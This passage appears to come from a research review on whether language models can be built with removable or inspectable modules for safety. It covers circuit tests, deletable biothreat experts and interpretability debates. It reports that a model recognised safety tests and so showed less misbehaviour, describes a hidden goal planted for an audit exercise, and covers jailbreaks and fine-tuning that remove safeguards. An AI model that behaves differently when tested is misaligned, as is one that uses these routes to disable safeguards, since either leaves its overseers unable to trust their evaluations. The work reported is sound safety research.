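For the John and Mary circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so parts of the model outside the circuit may become active when the object is romantic. The circuit for years diverged less, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

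Some of these failures may come from the replacement activations. The researchers allowed the two prompts in a pair to differ in more ways than earlier studies had. In a third task, completing a function's documentation, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, and the circuit tended to copy a word from it.

### Relearning and further training

A relearning test can distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that has only stopped showing it, as the unlearned models in the GRAM experiments had. The test should compare how fast the model relearns the subject with how fast a model that never saw the relevant data learns it, since general knowledge gives any model a head start.

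The strongest evidence comes from repeating all these checks after further training, because a module that existed once may not last. After arithmetic fine-tuning, for example, the 72 heads of Llama's box-tracking circuit still worked but no longer accounted for all of the model's accuracy. Likewise, a module that passes the checks before instruction tuning may handle only part of its task afterwards. The control model has to go through the same further training, or the comparison no longer isolates the method's effect.

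### Backup routes

Removing the other parts one at a time can't establish that nothing else does the job. Suppose a correct answer requires a signal of 1 in the residual stream. Module M writes this signal. A later component, B, reads the stream and adds whatever is missing, which is normally 0. Removing B alone doesn't change the answer, and neither does removing M alone, because B then adds 1. The answer fails only if we remove both, so single ablations would make both M and B look useless.

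Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads that supply the name in the John and Mary task reduces the right name's lead by only 0.28 from 2.57 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. The researchers also prove that no score based only on how each part behaves in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore compute

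score of part *u* = size of *u*'s effect with M removed − size of *u*'s effect with M present,

where a part's effect is the change in output when it is removed. In the example, B scores 1 and an irrelevant part scores 0. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. It worked only when the researchers removed the right three heads first. That is a limitation for someone exploring an unknown model, but designers of an intended module know which part to remove.

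Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect. Instead of just deleting that signal, the researchers changed its strength, *λ*, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other components contributed to the answer. A component that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal is weak enough. Most contributions instead followed a straight line,

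contribution = *a* + *γλ*.

With *a* = 1 and *γ* = −2, a component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call a component like this, which opposes the answer in the intact model, a counterweight. They found that 52 of 81 components were counterweights, but they had selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share may differ elsewhere. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the John and Mary circuit were also counterweights.

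On either account, a single ablation understates M's importance. But Gong and colleagues' score would miss the counterweight in this example, because it compares only the sizes of effects, and −1 and +1 have the same size. Searching again after removing a circuit can also miss a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports searching four models in this way for a second circuit that represents whether something is alive. The search found no strong, compact circuit, but a backup might be spread over many more connections or be detectable only with different prompts.

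### Small choices in the measurement

The results of these tests also depend on how one switches a part off. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the John and Mary circuit. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%, meaning that the right name's lead in the circuit alone was 87% of its lead in the whole model. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median faithfulness rose well above 100%.

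The result even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 200% and 67%, which average to 133%.

The replacement values also partly define the job. Activations from a similar prompt still carry the information the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Zeros remove that information too, so the circuit itself has to compute that a name comes next. Neither choice is wrong, but designers should decide which job they mean before they see the results.

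How researchers extract and compare circuits can matter even more. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then compared a dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap between the ten most connected attention heads in each circuit was 0.67 when they broke ties by the heads' order in the model, but 0.03 when they broke them at random. Many heads tied, so the first rule tended to pick the same heads in both models. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline.

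Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the threshold, the treatment of ties, and a random baseline. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) extracts a circuit at several thresholds and keeps only the connections that appear every time. With nine settings on Gemma-2-2B, pairs of circuits for the same prompt had an average overlap of only 0.33. Requiring agreement across thresholds avoids the arbitrary choice of a single threshold, but all nine circuits came from the same initial analysis and would share its errors.

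### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against another arbitrary choice, the examples used to find a circuit. Their method runs an existing discovery algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving out each example with probability *p*. If a component appears in reliably more than a share *τ* of the resulting circuits, the method certifies it as in. If it is absent from more than that share, the method certifies it as out, and otherwise it abstains. The decision is meant to survive any *r* changes to the examples, where

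*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down,

and one change adds, removes or replaces an example. For images, *τ* was 0.95 and *p* was 0.6, so *r* is 1. For the three language tasks in GPT-2 small, *r* ranged from 8 to 59. The largest values required *p* = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run when there are 100 to choose from.

The proof covers somewhat less than the theorem claims. It shows, with 99.9% confidence, that a certified component keeps its majority after up to *r* changes. That majority could still fall below *τ*, and the method would then abstain. Components it abstained on the first time have no guarantee, so they might enter the new circuit.

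The guarantee also applies only to one model, one discovery algorithm and one way of switching parts off. It doesn't cover further training or show that the circuit is the one the model uses. If the algorithm is run only on the intact model, it will probably leave out a dormant backup every time, and the method will then certify that the backup is not part of the circuit.

Certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than uncertified ones. On ImageNet photographs, they correctly classified 95% of the images of their own class, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the whole network. Anani and colleagues also show that certification drops neurons that respond to incidental things, such as wrists in pictures of watches. But the accuracy test uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that classified every picture as a crocodile would score 100%.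 Showing that a circuit can distinguish its class from others would also require testing it on images of other classes.

### Training on the measure used as proof

A high score is good evidence for a module if networks without one rarely reach it. Suppose that 60% of ordinary networks with a real module score above 0.9, but only 2% of those without one do. A score above 0.9 then multiplies the odds of a real module by 30. If training rewards the score directly, perhaps 99% of networks with a module and 95% of those without one will exceed 0.9, and the same score multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Training raises the score by whatever change is easiest, which may be rescaling weights or duplicating clusters rather than forming a module.

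Searching for a circuit has a similar effect, even though the model's weights stay fixed. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four common algorithms to test whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the algorithm, the higher-scoring circuit gave the model's answer less often. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced activations, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact model. In 96 of 100 selected cases where the scores ranked the circuits wrongly, restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking.

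The score and the test on new prompts disagree partly because the score compares whole probability distributions, while the test counts only answers. The loss from choosing the worse circuit can also be small. In a separate experiment, the researchers automatically swapped some components of known circuits for others and compared the resulting circuits. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the circuits that the score wrongly preferred gave the model's answer less often, by an average of one to four percentage points in four tasks for pretrained language models and 0.1 to 11.6 points in ten tasks for small, partly artificial models. But when the replacement activations were zeros, the score favoured the worse circuit in 53% of pairs on the task of choosing a later year, and the average loss was 25.5 points.

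Designers who train for clusterability should therefore rely on measures they didn't use in training, such as the effect of removing the module on unfamiliar inputs, or the speed of relearning afterwards. They also have to limit how often they use these measures. If they train fifty versions and report the one with the slowest relearning, they have optimised for that measure too, and need to test the chosen version in a new way.

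## What would intended structure be worth for safety?

A developer could use a module for safety in four ways: to remove a dangerous ability, monitor it, audit it, or remove a harmful aim. The evidence is best for removing an ability, which works only if the rest of the model can't do the module's job. Monitoring works only if the model can't do that job while the module is inactive. An audit requires a module small enough to understand, with few connections to the rest of the model, all of them known. Removing an aim requires the model's aims to be separate from its skills.

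### Removing or restricting an ability

GRAM can switch a subject off for some users, but only in a model pretrained for that purpose. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to do the same with three finished MoE models. Their method has three steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that texts on biological threats use most, relative to general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
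2. Let the threat texts update only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. General text runs without the new experts, and extra penalties teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart.
3. Delete the new experts, then apply the unlearning method RMU to what remains. RMU pushes the model's activations on threat texts towards a random direction.

The researchers measured the models' dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They also fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences, to see whether the knowledge returned.

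| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts put back, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

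Deleting the new experts removes about a third of the above-chance score in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and a sixth in Gemma 4. RMU accounts for most of the remaining drop. Fine-tuning then returns Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their scores before RMU, so it seems to undo the unlearning but not the deletion. This is the best evidence so far that training can move part of an existing ability into modules that a developer can delete.

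Deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score. This is a fairly weak control, because the model relies on the new experts far more than on random ones when it processes biology texts. A stricter control would delete the experts that the original model uses most for such texts.

The developers get a better result if they put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model, and then delete them again. During fine-tuning, the router sends related text to the new experts, so deleting them removes much of the relearned knowledge. But this protects only against the developers' own fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the public model will fine-tune it without those experts, so the 63.0% is probably a better guide to how much knowledge could return. Training on biology texts might restore more.

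The deletion also removed harmless biology, much of which was evidently in the module along with the dangerous part. On ten biology and health subjects from MMLU, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone, while its scores on other subjects differed by only one point. Putting the new experts back for authorised users restores much of the lost knowledge, but not all. On WMDP-Bio, Qwen3.5 returned to 80.8%, close to its original score, while Intern-S2 reached only 61.9%. After fine-tuning, the full models were still 2 to 6 points below originals that had been fine-tuned in the same way.

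### Filtering and unlearning

A developer who wants nobody to have the ability can leave the relevant texts out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version kept the documents that a classifier labeled harmless in the last stage of pretraining. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

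The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful text, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. Fine-tuning the filtered models in the same way did not change their scores.

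O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect good training texts to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP exams and texts cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

A model trained on filtered data can still use a missing fact if somebody puts it in the prompt, and so could a model whose module had been removed. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. Filtering also can't be applied to a model that is already trained, and it gives every user the same restrictions. A removable module is worth its extra complexity mainly when some users need the ability or the model already exists.

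Unlearning takes less compute than either, but it is the least durable. Jin and colleagues compared their own method with nine unlearning methods. After the same fine-tuning, their public models had the lowest scores in all six combinations of model and subject. In biology, they scored 20 to 33 points below the best usable rival. In cybersecurity, where the original models knew less, the gap was 1.5 to 13 points.

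### Monitoring a module

EMO suggests watching which experts are active, and the relocated experts show what such a signal might look like. After training, they received 65% to 76% of the router's weight on biology threat texts and at most about 20% on general text. The difference is clear on average, but it mostly identifies the subject. A student revising virology and somebody planning an attack could activate the same experts. A classifier that reads the conversation can also recognise virology.

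Monitoring doesn't require modules, because a probe can read a pattern spread over thousands of neurons, wherever pretraining put it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, praised probes as a simple and boring technique that works. A module would have an advantage only if every route to the dangerous behaviour ran through it, since a probe may miss a second route. No one has yet demonstrated that a module in a large model meets this condition, and doing so would require the tests for backup routes described earlier.

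Cleaner parts don't necessarily make better monitors. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that probes built on a few sparse-autoencoder features mostly did not handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary probes, although the team had expected them to.

### Auditing a smaller part

An auditor who has to inspect one module instead of a whole model saves work only if the module is readable. A quarter of EMO's experts can handle many subjects alone, but that quarter still contains more than three billion weights. The circuits that people have read in full are far smaller. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes work by Gao and colleagues on sparse models trained on Python code, in which a circuit of a dozen nodes chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. Larger and sparser models combined more ability with simpler circuits,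 which is encouraging, but the tasks were simple algorithms that the researchers wrote by hand. A safety auditor may need to find out whether a module helps anyone make a pathogen, which is a much less definite question than which quotation mark comes next.

Even a readable module might not be enough for an audit, because its effect depends on the signals it receives from the rest of the model through the residual stream. An auditor also has to know which signals can arrive. Causal-diagram training could restrict them in principle, but its successes involve a few variables in small networks or artificial tasks. Google DeepMind sees some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough to use in leading models.

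### Locating a harmful aim

Virology can be separated from other topics in the data because people can usually tell which papers are about it, and many of its facts appear in only a small share of documents. Honesty and planning can't be separated this way, because a model can use the same planning skill to fix a program or to hide a fault in it, and it needs to understand lies to detect them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and fails for tendencies such as insulting people or complying with bad requests because these need no particular facts. Earlier researchers had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining, and the resulting models, once trained to be safe, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The explanation is a conjecture, since it rests on comparing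 studies that differ in many other ways. If it is right, routing texts about deception into a module would isolate some knowledge about deception but leave the model still able to deceive.

The diamond-and-ghost agent of Cloud and colleagues is the closest demonstration of an aim that can be removed, but its training relied on labelled episodes. A developer who worries that a language model has a hidden aim has no such labels and may not know what the aim is.

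Some methods can find or weaken a trait without a module. Google DeepMind describes an exercise in which researchers fine-tuned a hidden goal into a model and other teams tried to discover it. Sparse autoencoders proved useful for this, although the researchers had put the goal there deliberately.

A second case involved a real product, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because it recognised the tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They were able to weaken the model's recognition of tests without a module designed for it. But the correction was only partial, and weakening this recognition does not remove whatever makes the model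 misbehave.

### Do safeguards stand apart from the pretrained model?

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning. If that training produced a distinct part, it would be an existing example of a safety module. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measured how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a given prompt. At each layer, they give the fine-tuned layer and its pretrained version the same stream vector *x* and compute

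pretrained part = pretrained layer(*x*)

fine-tuned part = fine-tuned layer(*x*) − pretrained layer(*x*).

They add up each part over all layers at the prompt's last token. The tuning contribution, TuCo, is then

TuCo = size of the fine-tuned total / (size of the pretrained total + size of the fine-tuned total),

where size means the sum of the absolute values. In a one-layer model with two coordinates, suppose the pretrained layer would add (3, 1) and the fine-tuned layer adds (3, 2). The two parts are (3, 1) and (0, 1), their sizes are 4 and 1, and TuCo is 1/5, or 0.2.

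The fine-tuned part influences behaviour. Making it 25% larger in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. TuCo was lower when adversarial prompts got past a model's safeguards than when they failed. When each successful prompt was paired with each failed one in Llama 2 13B, the successful prompt had the lower TuCo in 87% of pairs. That figure is based on few successes, since only about 1% of the prompts worked on that model. It was above 80% in four of the six models, but 66% in Vicuna 13B and 51%, about chance, in Llama 3 8B, where hardly any prompts succeeded.

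Safeguards thus seem to fail partly because the changes from fine-tuning have less influence on the response. This fits the wrappers that Jain and colleagues describe, which leave an old ability intact underneath. But TuCo can't show that safeguards form a module, because any fine-tuned model equals its pretrained version plus a difference, even if training changed every weight slightly. Removing the whole difference would restore the base model, removing the assistant's skills along with its refusals.

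Studies of individual components come closer to finding a part of the model responsible for safety. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that refusals in four chat models depended heavily on a small share of the attention heads. Many of the same heads mattered for every harmful request tested, and they were mostly in the middle and upper layers. A safeguard that depends on so few heads is easier to disable than one spread across the whole model.

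Huang and colleagues therefore trained models with randomly chosen attention heads switched off, so that no small group could become indispensable. Refusals then depended on more heads and withstood adversarial prompts considerably better, and the models remained about as useful.

Experts show a less uniform pattern. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared how routers treat harmful and harmless requests. The difference was concentrated in relatively few experts in OLMoE and an open OpenAI model, but was more spread out in Mixtral, which has only eight large experts per layer. These routing differences may partly reflect the subjects of harmful requests. If a router sends questions about explosives to one expert and questions about recipes to another, that doesn't necessarily mean the first expert is specialized for refusal.

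Designers should probably want dangerous abilities concentrated and safeguards spread out, because either is easiest to delete when it sits in one place. A dedicated refusal module might help the developer of a closed model inspect its refusals, but in a model with public weights it would give attackers an easy target.

### Can anyone understand the parts?

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers. They regard a large model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could explain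 the model, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller one. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study and control patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

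Their objection is serious for audits but hardly affects removal. Jin and colleagues deleted experts without understanding any of their neurons, then tested the resulting model's behaviour. The argument about length is also weaker for a network with enforced boundaries, because a list of which modules can influence which others could be short even if a description of their contents would be long. The list would be useful only if the boundaries held, and no one has made them hold in a large pretrained model.

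Interpretability researchers have replied in different ways. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that people built neural networks and can examine them completely, unlike living things. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the developers of the sparse Python models, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing and cites the models' increasingly simple circuits as progress. Google DeepMind's team has largely given up that goal for now and prefers partial understanding that solves a measurable problem, as in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, likewise treats interpretability as one layer of defence among several and doubts that any current method will be highly reliable for superintelligent systems.

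Potts also concedes that, as of August 2025, there was no clear case of interpretability making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible. To judge the risk of a particular model, Potts would turn first to adversarial testing, but would also invest in interpretability over the long term for when such tests no longer suffice.
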